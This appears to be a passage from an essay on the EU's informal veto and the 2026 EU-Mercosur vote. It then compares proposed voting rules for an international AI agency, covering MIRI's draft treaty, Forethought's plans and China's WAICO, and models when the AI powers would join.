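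On 3 September 2025 the Commission instead presented a broad partnership agreement, which still needs ratification in every country, and a separate interim agreement containing only the trade provisions. The interim agreement needed only a qualified majority in the Council and the consent of the European Parliament. It would lapse when the partnership agreement took effect, so if a national parliament rejected the partnership agreement, the interim one could continue.

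Gisèle Jourda, a Socialist who reported on the matter for the Senate's foreign affairs committee, accused the Commission of changing the legal basis to escape a possible veto. The change removed a veto, whereas a switch of treaty article for farm tariffs in the 1970s had given governments one. The French government had promised the Senate in June 2023 that it would oppose any such split, but it did not prevent this one.

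### Italy's decision

Without a legal veto, France needed a blocking minority, and in mid-December it seemed to have one. In CAP Reform's *The looming Mercosur tragedy*, the economist Alan Matthews counted France, Poland, Italy, Ireland, Austria and Hungary against the Mercosur agreement. Belgium would abstain because its federal and regional governments could not agree. Denmark, which held the Presidency, planned a vote for that week. Matthews expected the agreement to fail.

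France asked to postpone the decision on the EU-Mercosur agreement, and Italy agreed that more time was needed. On 18 December, the heads of government put off the decision after last-minute efforts to persuade the two countries, according to *EU-Mercosur agreement on hold until January* (2025), a report by the Spanish trade association amec.

The Commission used the extra weeks to win over Italy. Corlin reports in *EU member states back Mercosur deal, French MEPs vow fight in Parliament* that its offers in these months included early access to €45 billion of farm funds from 2028 and a freeze of the carbon border tax on fertilisers. Giorgia Meloni's government had good reason to be open to persuasion, because Italian industry wanted the agreement even though the main farmers' union did not.

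EU governments voted on the Mercosur agreements by written procedure on 9 January 2026. The Council of the European Union's *EU-Mercosur Agreements* (2026) set out four questions, on whether to sign each of the two agreements and whether to send each to the European Parliament, with answers due by five o'clock that afternoon. France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against. Belgium abstained and Italy voted in favour.

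Romano (2026) reports in *Mercosur, the next steps after the painful green light from the Twenty-Seven* that the 21 governments in favour represented 68.8 per cent of the Union's population. The other six therefore represented 31.2 per cent. Excluding Belgium, which has about 2.6 per cent of the population on Eurostat's figures, the five that voted no represented roughly 28.6 per cent. A blocking minority needs at least four states, so they had enough states but too small a share of the population.

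The table shows how close the result was. Withholding support means either abstaining or voting no.

| Situation | States in favour | Population in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual vote | 21 | 68.8% | Passes |
| Belgium votes no instead of abstaining | 21 | 68.8% | Passes |
| The Netherlands withholds support | 20 | About 64.8% | Fails |
| Italy withholds support | 20 | About 56% | Fails |
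| Spain withholds support | 20 | About 58% | Fails |

Italy was decisive because it was the only large country still undecided, but a Dutch abstention would also have been just enough to change the result. Jourda had listed the Netherlands among the governments with objections in late 2024. Romano quotes Nicolai von Ondarza, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, who found it unusual for the Union to take such an important step with such a small majority and without France.

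A no vote, such as Ireland's, does not always show how strongly a government objects. According to Matthews, Irish ministers had hinted in December that their vote would depend on whether a blocking minority was likely. By 9 January they could vote no to please their farmers without stopping the agreement.

### Why France did not claim a vital interest

This was close to an ideal case for the informal veto, which France had invented to protect its farmers. France's objection related directly to the decision under discussion, so a veto claim would have met the condition France recorded at Stuttgart in 1983. The objection also had almost complete support at home. Brussels Signal's *French Parliament calls for ditching Mercosur deal* (2025) reported that the lower house passed a resolution against the agreement in November by 244 votes to 1. The Senate followed in December by 343 to 1.

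Yet nobody in the Senate debate mentioned the Luxembourg Compromise, and neither did the Sénat's *Résolution européenne visant à demander au Gouvernement français de saisir la Cour* (2025), which asked the government to vote no and to seek an opinion from the Court of Justice. One centrist senator, Ludovic Haye, came close to the old doctrine when he said that Europe's founders had not meant to force a country into agreements contrary to its "essential interests", but he did not propose acting on the idea. Olivier Cadic, the only senator to vote against the resolution, complained that his colleagues were demanding a national veto where France had no legal one.

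On 8 January, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would vote against the Mercosur trade agreement, thereby accepting that there would be a vote. *EU countries greenlight Mercosur free trade deal* (Sexton and Burke, 2026) quotes him calling the agreement one "from another age" and pointing to the unanimous opposition of France's political forces.

A statement of reasons that France attached to its vote, which the Council has kept secret, could still change this picture. In the Council of the European Union's *Public access to documents* (2026), a draft reply of 18 May to a request for the papers, officials proposed releasing the voting results but argued that releasing the French statement could harm relations with the Mercosur countries. A member of the European Parliament appealed against the refusal in June, in a second Council file, on the grounds that France's objections were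 already public. If France invoked the compromise in that statement, voters could not see that it had done so, and the result did not change.

The opponents also represented enough people to request a delay under the successor to the Ioannina decision. The senators did not discuss this right, and press accounts of the vote do not mention a request. France had already obtained a three-week delay in December without using it, because the agreement's supporters could not be sure of a majority while Italy hesitated. Once Italy had decided, a request would have delayed the vote a little longer at most.

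France may have kept quiet because it expected no help. Britain had left the EU. Spain, which France had supported over air safety in 1999, was one of the agreement's leading advocates and could have blocked it by withholding its vote. Macron had also wavered. Senators reminded the government that he had spoken favourably of the agreement on 6 November and promised a firm French no the following week. Such a recent change of position would have made a claim of vital interest hard to take seriously.

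In 1993 France won changes to a farm trade agreement partly by threatening to invoke the compromise. In 2026, on the same kind of question and with a stronger mandate from parliament, it relied on the vote count and lost. Reestman and Beukers could rightly reply that disuse alone does not end a pledge, but if this one did not seem worth mentioning in 2026, it is hard to think of a farm dispute in which it would.

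The vote also fits the narrower version of the argument about enforcement. The Union could outvote France on tariffs fairly safely because the agreement needs little French cooperation. Even if French customs officers refused to apply the lower duties, Brazilian beef could still enter through Rotterdam and travel to France within the single market.

### Safeguards and court action after the vote

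France did obtain some protection for its farmers. The Union will monitor imports of sensitive farm products from Mercosur and can temporarily withdraw the tariff concessions if the imports disrupt the market. The Commission had proposed to open an investigation when prices or import volumes moved by more than 10 per cent. The European Parliament reduced the threshold to 5 per cent, and the governments accepted this on the day of the vote. Nicolas Forissier, the French trade minister, told the Senate that under the Commission's proposal, provisional measures would follow within 21 days and the investigation would end within four months.

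Forissier attributed the stronger safeguards to French pressure. Several senators thought them nearly worthless, since the clause offers only temporary relief and leaves the import quotas unchanged. The regulation was before the Council for adoption on 23 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

The French government had declined to ask the Court for an opinion before the vote. Forissier argued that a request would not suspend the procedure or stop the Council from voting. In January the European Parliament instead asked the Court whether the agreements are compatible with the treaties. The case, Opinion 1/26, was still pending in May, when a Council of the European Union (2026) agenda included a request for permission to intervene in it. An agreement that the Court finds incompatible cannot enter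 into force unless the parties amend it or the Union changes its treaties.

On 27 February, after Argentina and Uruguay had ratified, the Commission decided to apply the interim trade agreement provisionally (ERT, *European Business Coalition Fully Supports the Provisional Application of the EU–Mercosur Agreement*, 2026). Opponents are now relying on the judges and on the European Parliament, which must still consent to the agreement. A ruling that the Commission was wrong to split the agreement could give France back the legal veto it lost in September 2025.

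### The 2026 debate on unanimity

In September 2026 eleven member states sent a letter about vetoes in foreign policy. Governments that value unanimity replied, and proposals on accession talks followed in the autumn. These all concern legal vetoes, not the Luxembourg Compromise, because the treaties require unanimity for most foreign policy decisions and for admitting a new member.

Legal vetoes are hard to remove. The Lisbon Treaty lets the heads of government extend majority voting to more areas of foreign policy without a new treaty, except for military and defence matters, but they must agree unanimously, so any government can block the change to keep its veto. In accession talks, governments have also required unanimity for intermediate steps, such as opening and closing negotiations on each group of subjects. Majority voting on those steps would give governments far fewer chances to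 obstruct a candidate, while each state would keep its veto over the final decision to admit it.

If the EU moved to majority voting in foreign policy, a government that objected to a decision could probably still stop the vote. The Lisbon clause that lets one state do this for vital reasons seems broad enough to cover new areas of majority voting. The government would have to explain its objection, but it would not have to persuade other governments to withhold their votes, which Cameron failed to do in 2014.

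## Voting rules in proposals for an international AI agency, 2023–2026

In 1965 France could boycott the Council for seven months because its partners did not want a Community without it. An international body that set, checked or enforced rules on advanced AI (an "AI agency") would depend similarly on the United States and China (the "AI powers"), because it could not do without their companies and computing capacity.

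In 2023, proposals for an international AI agency were still mostly outlines. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, noted that few people had tried to write concrete proposals. Several texts since then specify who would decide and by what majority.

### What an AI agency would decide

An agency with real powers would make at least six kinds of decision. Most examples in the table come from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

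| Decision | Example | What an AI power could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | A list of permitted training methods | Usually little, but a great deal if its companies rely on a method left off the list |
| Limits on training | A cap on the computation used to train one model | Its lead, or its chance of catching up |
| Inspections | Visits to data centres, access to training code | Military and commercial secrets |
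| Responses to violations | Sanctions, or action to stop a forbidden project | Trade, supplies of chips, possibly its physical security |
| Budget | Each member's contribution | Money it could easily afford |
| Membership | Who may join, and who sits on the governing body | Influence over every later vote |

Inspections and limits on training would most obviously affect vital interests. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetical operations. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that figure by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. China and the United States would therefore have to ban training at a scale their companies had already reached. Inspectors would also need access to the code and data behind larger training runs, and Scher and colleagues concede that this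 could leak sensitive information.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its membership is a delicate issue for China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without signing the treaty, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The other subjects are riskier than they appear. A list of approved training methods could have political consequences even if it sounds technical, as happened when the Community used health and safety rules to limit British working hours. Even a budget vote can give a government leverage in another dispute, as the vote on farm prices did for Britain in 1982.

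### A council of two

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Their draft puts an Executive Council in charge, initially with only the United States and China as members. The Council would set policy, adopt the budget, approve challenge inspections and appoint the head of a technical body that runs the system day to day.

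Council decisions would need consensus, and a proposal would fail without it, so the rule is effectively unanimity. Each member could also veto the technical body's decisions, so the other members could never outvote an AI power.

The other parties would have to obey the rules but would have no vote, although the Council could invite some of them to its debates. Any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors, so a laboratory in France would need permission from Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues expect other states to accept this in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and mention sanctions where these are not enough. They also allow the Council to add members, each of which would have a veto.

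If one inspector refuses to approve a training run, the run does not go ahead, but if one government refuses to change the cap on training, the old cap stays, which favours whichever government wants looser limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap left unchanged for four years would permit models that would have needed about 80 times as much computation when it was set. The draft also restricts research to slow this trend, but the cap would probably still need regular tightening.

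In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten the cap immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, so an AI power that opposed it would be bound by it for a month at most. Germany had less protection in 1985, when the Commission's cut in cereal prices applied for as long as ministers failed to agree.

The rule on inspections seems harder to defend. Read on its own, the article on the Council would let a government block a challenge inspection of its own data centres by withholding consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the convention's own council vote against it. The two AI powers would, however, continue to check on each other through their own intelligence services.

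### Votes in proportion to use or investment

Extra votes can also protect a powerful state. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, commodity organisations began to weight votes after the First World War, and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank later did the same. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has examined Intelsat as a possible model. The United States and its allies created Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

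Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes no voting rule for AI and leaves voting shares to future work. It does detail Intelsat's rule, which based each member's votes on its use of the system. The founders first estimated that use from international telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so no decision could pass against it.

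On fourteen kinds of important decision in Intelsat, the Americans also needed 12.5 per cent of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European government had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay a contract for two months, but could not block it if Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States. The six governments in Luxembourg later promised to look for agreement "within a reasonable time", whereas Intelsat's founders had set a specific time limit for some decisions. In practice, Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously.

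The American majority in Intelsat was temporary. To get a quick agreement, the United States promised to renegotiate, and the permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped its voting share at 40 per cent. The United States cared most about the early choices, such as the type of satellite, and expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. Intelsat is a case of a dominant state giving up a guaranteed majority, but armed forces had their own satellite systems, so its members were not voting on the most sensitive uses of the technology.

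Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes specific vote shares but warns that many of its numbers are probably wrong. It describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent.

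Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States could provide on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, how to enforce the rules or whether to amend the treaty, would need a two-thirds majority. Members would also need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, a thousand times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. That approval is not listed as a major decision, so the United States could apparently grant or refuse it alone.

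The summary of the plan adds a second condition for major decisions, that two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must agree. The attached draft treaty omits this condition, which could allow the United States to take every major decision alone. Companies may buy part of the 23 per cent of shares set aside for later investors, but they get no votes. If companies bought the full 23 per cent and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 per cent, or 67.5 per cent, just enough for a major decision.

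China could join only as an ordinary investor, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent, the other members could reach two-thirds without it. China therefore could not block any decision by itself, while the United States would control most decisions.

The plan would restrain the United States through physical and technical controls as well as votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founding government would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If technically feasible, decrypting a finished model would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The European Union's refugee scheme had no comparable safeguard against members that refused to cooperate.

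### China's organisation and its two-thirds rule

The Chinese government has already set up a much less powerful organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Caixin Global (2026), the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and WAICO is outside the UN system. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July.

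Under Article 7 of the agreement, a Council of all the members decides by consensus (Magliveras 2026). If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend.

With 29 members, 20 would have to be present, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, but that is only 65 per cent of 20. If all 29 voted, a proposal would need 20 votes to pass, and China would need nine allies to block it. The organisation could start much smaller, because the agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Two members would then be a quorum, and one could decide alone if the other abstained.

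On this account, China, an AI power, has signed a treaty that gives it no reserved powers and under which other states could lawfully outvote it. Equal votes suit a membership drawn largely from Asia, Africa and Latin America, since developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. Magliveras mentions no deadline for reaching consensus and nobody with the authority to end the search for it. The Council's rules of procedure may have to settle when members can stop seeking consensus and vote, which the six left open in 1966.

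China risks little by accepting the two-thirds rule. WAICO's listed functions are to match AI suppliers with countries that need AI, help members build their abilities, align strategies and technical standards, and promote research cooperation. They cover only civilian AI and include no power to cap training, inspect data centres or punish violations. A member can also leave on a year's notice. The Council sets each member's budget contribution, however, so China could in theory lose a vote on what it pays. Magliveras thinks the organisation might one day issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, and the two-thirds rule would then matter far more.

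### Written protections and informal ones

The four voting rules protect the AI powers in different ways.

| Model | Who decides | Majority needed | Protection for the AI powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | A council of the United States and China | Unanimity | A legal veto for each |
| Intelsat from 1964, described by Forethought | A committee with votes weighted by use | A majority, plus 12.5% from other members on important decisions | A guaranteed majority for the United States |
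| Forethought's 2026 plan | A board with votes weighted by investment | A majority, or two-thirds on major decisions | 52% for the United States, nothing for China |
| WAICO, described by Magliveras | A council of all members | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting | A duty to seek consensus first |

None of these voting rules relies on an informal veto like the European Community's. Where an AI power has a secure veto, the formal rules provide it. Scher and colleagues take their precedents mainly from arms control, and Forethought takes its own from satellites, so the comparison with the Luxembourg Compromise has to come from outside these proposals.

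### What the United States has said

The American government has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected every attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. At a summit in India the following February, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and argued that rules for AI had to be local (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

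President Donald Trump took the same position at the UN in September 2026, calling international control a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, his administration sees governance by an international body as an obstacle to innovation. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

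These objections are to international control as such and do not mention voting rules. But in June 2026 a senior State Department official saw possible benefits in working with other countries on some harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

The United States has also made arrangements directly with China. Three days after Trump's speech, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which match closely except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Before a summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI (The Straits Times, *US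 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Either government would probably call military decisions and serious incidents vital interests. The United States has been willing to discuss them in a setting where nobody can outvote it.

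### What China has said

The Chinese government has been much friendlier to international bodies. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework. CSIS finds that China has consistently favoured inclusive, consensus-based governance for several years. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records China's statement in June 2026 that all parties were welcome to join WAICO.

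China has been less clear about whether it would accept binding rules. When Chinese officials proposed the organisation in 2025, they stressed national sovereignty and said each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. They also described the UN as the main channel for governing AI. China gives up little by preferring the UN, because China has a legal veto in the Security Council and is not bound by the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, cannot make binding rules either, as Magliveras points out.

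WAICO's two-thirds rule goes further, since other members can outvote China. But accepting majority decisions on technical cooperation does not commit a government to letting a majority limit which AI models its companies may train.

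## Whether an informal veto could bring AI powers into a majority-voting agency

An AI agency could keep majority voting in its charter while its members promised, outside the charter, not to outvote any member that claimed a vital interest. For the United States and China, this would be safer than plain majority voting but less safe than a legal veto. Whether either would join on those terms depends on what it gains from the agency, how much it could lose in a vote, and how much it trusts other governments to keep the promise.

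### A condition for joining

A simple condition captures these considerations. An AI power gains from joining if

B − qL(1 − h) − D > 0

where

- B is its yearly gain from membership, compared with staying outside;
- q is the chance, in any year, that a majority would outvote it on a vital matter;
- L is what it would lose in such a vote;
- h is the chance that the other members honour its claim of a vital interest;
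- D is the yearly cost to it of the delay that vetoes cause, including other members' vetoes.

Suppose B is 10, q is 0.08 and L is 200. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. The expected yearly loss from lost votes is 0.08 × 200, or 16. Without a veto, h and D are both zero, and joining leaves the AI power 6 worse off each year. If the others honour three claims in four (h = 0.75) and delay reduces the benefit by 2 (D = 2), the expected loss from lost votes falls to 4 and joining leaves the AI power 4 better off each year.

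| Situation | Calculation | Yearly value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 10 − 16 | −6 |
| Others honour three claims in four | 10 − 4 − 2 | +4 |
| Others honour half the claims | 10 − 8 − 2 | 0 |
| Three in four, but a separate deal already provides 6 of the gain | 4 − 4 − 2 | −2 |
| Three in four, but a lost vote costs 1,000 | 10 − 20 − 2 | −12 |

In the first example with a veto, the other members must honour more than half of the veto claims for joining to be worthwhile. If the loss from being outvoted is 1,000, they must honour more than nine in ten. An informal promise might meet the lower standard but is unlikely to meet the higher one. Governments also tend to worry more about the worst case than the average, which would raise the required share further.

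A veto benefits its holder only if the losses it prevents, qLh a year, exceed the losses it causes, D. If the chance of losing a vital vote were 1 per cent instead of 8, the veto would prevent losses of 1.5 and cause losses of 2, so the AI power would do better with majority voting alone.

The other members would accept the veto only if the AI power's membership were worth more to them than the decisions it blocked. On the figures above, they would give way about six times in a hundred years (0.08 × 0.75). If having the AI power inside is worth 12 a year to them, they could lose up to 200 from each blocked decision before they would do better without it. But the value of its membership depends on which decisions it blocks, because an agency that exists to limit dangerous training gains little from a member that exempts its own training.

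### Gains, exit and repeated dealings

In 1966 the six members of the European Economic Community had large gains to protect, and the French and German governments could see them in their trade figures. The gains from an AI agency would mostly come from preventing accidents and conflicts, and these are harder to show to voters or to a sceptical defence ministry.

The United States and China seem to see some common dangers, since they have agreed to discuss the risks of AI and set up a channel for incidents. At their meetings in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But the two countries are also competing for AI supremacy, as AsiaOne puts it. A limit on training might make both safer and still favour whichever was ahead when it took effect.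 The six EEC members had rivalries too, but West Germany did not usually regard a richer France as a threat.

For now the American government sees no gain in an agency. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). If B is zero or negative, no value of h can make joining worthwhile. An informal veto can reassure a government that wants the agency but fears being outvoted, as Britain's did in 1971, but it cannot persuade one that rejects the agency altogether. The rest of the comparison therefore matters only if a later administration, or this one after a serious incident, comes to want binding rules.

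Leaving is also easier for an AI power than it was for France, whose threat to quit lost credibility as its farmers came to depend on the common market. In *Controlling Institutions*, a 2011 book on how powerful states influence international organisations, the political scientist Randall Stone argues that only the United States had attractive options for acting alone. He thought leaders in China, Japan and Europe could achieve most of their foreign policy aims only through such bodies. China has probably gained more freedom to act alone since then. The American government has shown that it is willing to leave, since Trump has directed officials to withdraw from several global bodies, according to Nextgov.

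An AI power might not need to leave the agency. Stone describes how the leading state in the G-7, a club of seven rich democracies, could gain leverage by threatening to move discussions to a different group. The United States and China already have their own AI dialogue, so either could let the agency go idle and talk there. B becomes smaller as that dialogue achieves more.

The number of decisions matters because an informal promise depends on members expecting to need one another again. Ministers in Brussels met often, set farm prices every year and adopted hundreds of other measures, so a government that gave way on herring one month could ask for something back the next. An AI agency might revise its limit on training only once or twice a year, and a single decision could matter more than all the others combined. A government that gave way on that decision could not be repaid with a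 concession on the budget.

Members of an agency that also approved inspections, technical standards and exemptions would have more chances to trade concessions. This is a reason to give the agency routine work from the start, even if members care mainly about a few large questions.

### Whether other governments would honour a claim

The Luxembourg veto depended on governments promising each other to withhold their votes, and those that kept the promise most faithfully expected to need the veto themselves. In an AI agency, the two AI powers would probably make most of the vital-interest claims about training and data centres. Some other states could face decisions that mattered as much to them, as the Netherlands and South Korea might on chip-making, but a country with no large AI industry would have less reason to withhold its vote to preserve a veto it might never use.

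Such countries may also hold back because they want the AI power to stay. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) observe that ordinary members join and fund international organisations knowing that powerful states often manipulate these organisations for their own purposes. Stone similarly argues that states with good alternatives cannot commit to obeying unfavourable rules when they care intensely about the outcome, so organisations develop informal procedures to accommodate them.

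The best recent test of whether states will defer to the United States on AI is discouraging. On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind", called the panel a significant overreach and asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine citing doubts about an expert whom Russia had nominated. Britain, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea spoke in support of the panel.

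This was a weak test, because the panel only writes reports and the other members risked little by ignoring the objection. The United States also asked for the vote, whereas a government relying on an informal veto tries to prevent a vote. Still, the result shows that close American allies do not automatically follow the United States on AI governance, so a promise to defer to it on vital matters would be a new commitment.

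How many allies a claimant needs depends on the voting rule. Suppose the agency has a board of 21 members with one vote each, and a proposal needs 14 votes to pass. To block it, the United States would need seven other members to withhold support, leaving 13 votes. In the Community of six, France needed one ally, which could be any member except Luxembourg. Even if China and the United States promised to protect each other, each would still have to find six more governments.

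A claim's chance of success also depends on how many allies the claimant can spare. Assume each ally keeps its promise 95 per cent of the time and decides independently of the others.

| Governments that have promised support | Chance that at least seven keep their word |
|---|---|
| 6 | None |
| 7 | About 70% |
| 8 | About 94% |

With exactly seven allies, a single defection defeats the claim. Each ally would have to be about 91 per cent reliable to give the claimant an even chance, the break-even point in the first example. One spare ally greatly improves the claimant's chances. In practice, however, governments would not decide independently. A claim that seems weak to one will probably seem weak to several, so the spare ally would help less than the table indicates.

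An informal veto also depends on whether the rule requires a fixed number of votes or a share of the votes cast. If 14 votes are always necessary, allies need only abstain, and they can tell their own citizens that they never opposed the measure. WAICO's two-thirds rule, which Magliveras describes, counts only members present and voting. If the claimant voted no and seven allies abstained, the proposal would pass with 13 of the 14 votes cast. To block it, the allies would have to vote against a text they might support, or stay away so that the meeting lacked the two-thirds attendance it needs, which would take eight absences out of 21. An agency should therefore require a fixed number of votes if it wants an informal veto to work, and count only the votes cast if it wants to discourage one.

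### Who could judge a claim

A government that knows its partners will give way has a reason to exaggerate the political pressure it faces. In *Knowing the Limits*, a chapter of her 2013 book, Kleine compares this to car insurance. A driver with full cover may drive less carefully or fake an accident, and the insurer cannot easily tell. Insurers respond by making drivers pay part of each claim or sending an expert to investigate. Kleine thinks neither method suits governments. They cannot set the right penalty in advance for events they did not foresee, and a court must apply rules consistently, which it cannot do when judging how much political pressure a government can bear.

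Her theory therefore relies on a judge that would lose by accepting the claim. The European Union adopts too many laws to choose a separate judge for each, so in her account the Presidency judges the claims. She argues that the other governments press it to drop proposals on which they could not trust it to judge impartially.

An AI agency would face far fewer decisions and could choose a judge each time. If the United States claimed a vital interest against a lower limit on training, the judge might be a government that strongly favours the lower limit but is otherwise friendly to the United States. China would be a poor choice. Everyone would believe an American claim that China accepted, but China would seldom accept one, and the United States would treat its refusals as hostile acts. In Europe, by contrast, a government could lose an argument to a Belgian or Italian chair without suspecting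 that the chair wanted to weaken its defences.

The evidence for a claim would also be harder to check. Kleine has in mind governments under pressure from their voters, and a foreign minister can learn much about that pressure from newspapers and opposition speeches. An AI power would more often cite military secrets it could not show to the judge. Outsiders would find China's internal politics particularly hard to understand.

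Kleine contrasts her theory with one she derives from Stone's work, in which a dominant state would insist on its claim rather than let another government decide whether the claim was justified. The two votes in 1982 and 1985 gave her theory mixed support even in Europe, which had no single dominant member. In an agency with two indispensable members, the theory derived from Stone's work seems more likely to hold. A chair could still help sort out the claims of the other nineteen members.

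WAICO has not settled the question for its own members. Magliveras reports that its Council will elect a chairperson, taking fair geographical distribution into account, but that the founding agreement does not specify the chairperson's powers.

### What the other members would gain

An informal veto is worse than a legal one for an AI power in almost every respect. It mainly benefits everyone else, who must decide what they are willing to concede.

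An informal veto would leave the majority rule in the charter. Members could vote on ordinary business from the first day, and could later vote more often without the AI powers' consent to an amendment. The Council began voting more often in 1986, before the Single European Act took effect. A legal veto is much harder to remove, because its holders must agree to give it up.

An informal veto could leave majority voting worth little if nobody dared to use it. The agency's staff might stop proposing limits that an AI power would reject, as the Commission may have done in the 1970s. This risk is serious, but the fair comparison is with an agency that the AI power has not joined, whose limits would not apply to it at all, or with one that has given it a legal veto.

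An informal veto would also be open to all members, so Kenya could claim it on the same terms as the United States or China. A charter that named those two as the only states with a veto would offend other governments and encourage India or the European Union to ask for the same.

This equality is partly fictional, since Kenya would struggle to find seven governments willing to withhold their votes to support it. To the extent that the equality is real, it has a drawback, because D rises for everyone, including the AI powers, if all 21 members make claims. In the first example with a veto, joining is no longer worthwhile if the loss from delay is 6 a year instead of 2. The equality would still help governments defend the arrangement at home, and smaller members with similar interests, such as chip producers, could agree in advance to support one another.

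Finally, the veto could shrink as members came to trust the agency. France blocked majority votes on farm policy in the 1960s but accepted defeat on a farm trade agreement in 2026, though no treaty had ever abolished its informal veto. An agency could likewise defer to members' objections often at first and very little later.

The same feature would worry the AI powers, because a veto that can fade with practice can disappear when its holder most needs it. A careful government would discount h from the start. The best answer is that the gains from membership may grow as the veto fades. France had more to lose by leaving in 1965 than in 1963, and it put up with more. If the agency gave its members something they came to depend on, such as reliable evidence of what rivals were training, an AI power might later tolerate a weaker veto than it would demand at the beginning.

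*Conclusions*, the last chapter of Stone (2011), argues that mixing formal votes with informal influence balances the interests of strong and weak states. Weaker members get rules that apply most of the time, and stronger ones get a way around them in emergencies. The balance fails if the stronger members go around the rules routinely. Stone found that the International Monetary Fund lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world by leaning too far towards American preferences. He also notes that the United States went around the UN Security Council when the Council failed to support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq. An AI agency could likewise lose legitimacy by favouring its strongest members, or be bypassed by them when it doesn't support their policies.

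### Objections and replies

An unwritten promise may not satisfy the people who have to approve membership. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The charter would let other countries outvote the United States, and the administration would have to tell senators that those countries had promised not to do so on anything important. The British Parliament heard such an assurance in 1971, and by 1974 Heath and Wilson disagreed about what it meant.

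The promise could, however, be at least partly written. The 1966 statement was a public document, and it reassured people even though no court could enforce it. The members of an AI agency could publish a similar declaration, and the Senate could add its own understanding of the declaration when it gave consent. That might win over undecided senators, but it would not bind the other members, and opponents of the treaty would point this out. China's leaders have no independent legislature to persuade, but they would have to believe that a board with many American allies on it would refrain from outvoting China.

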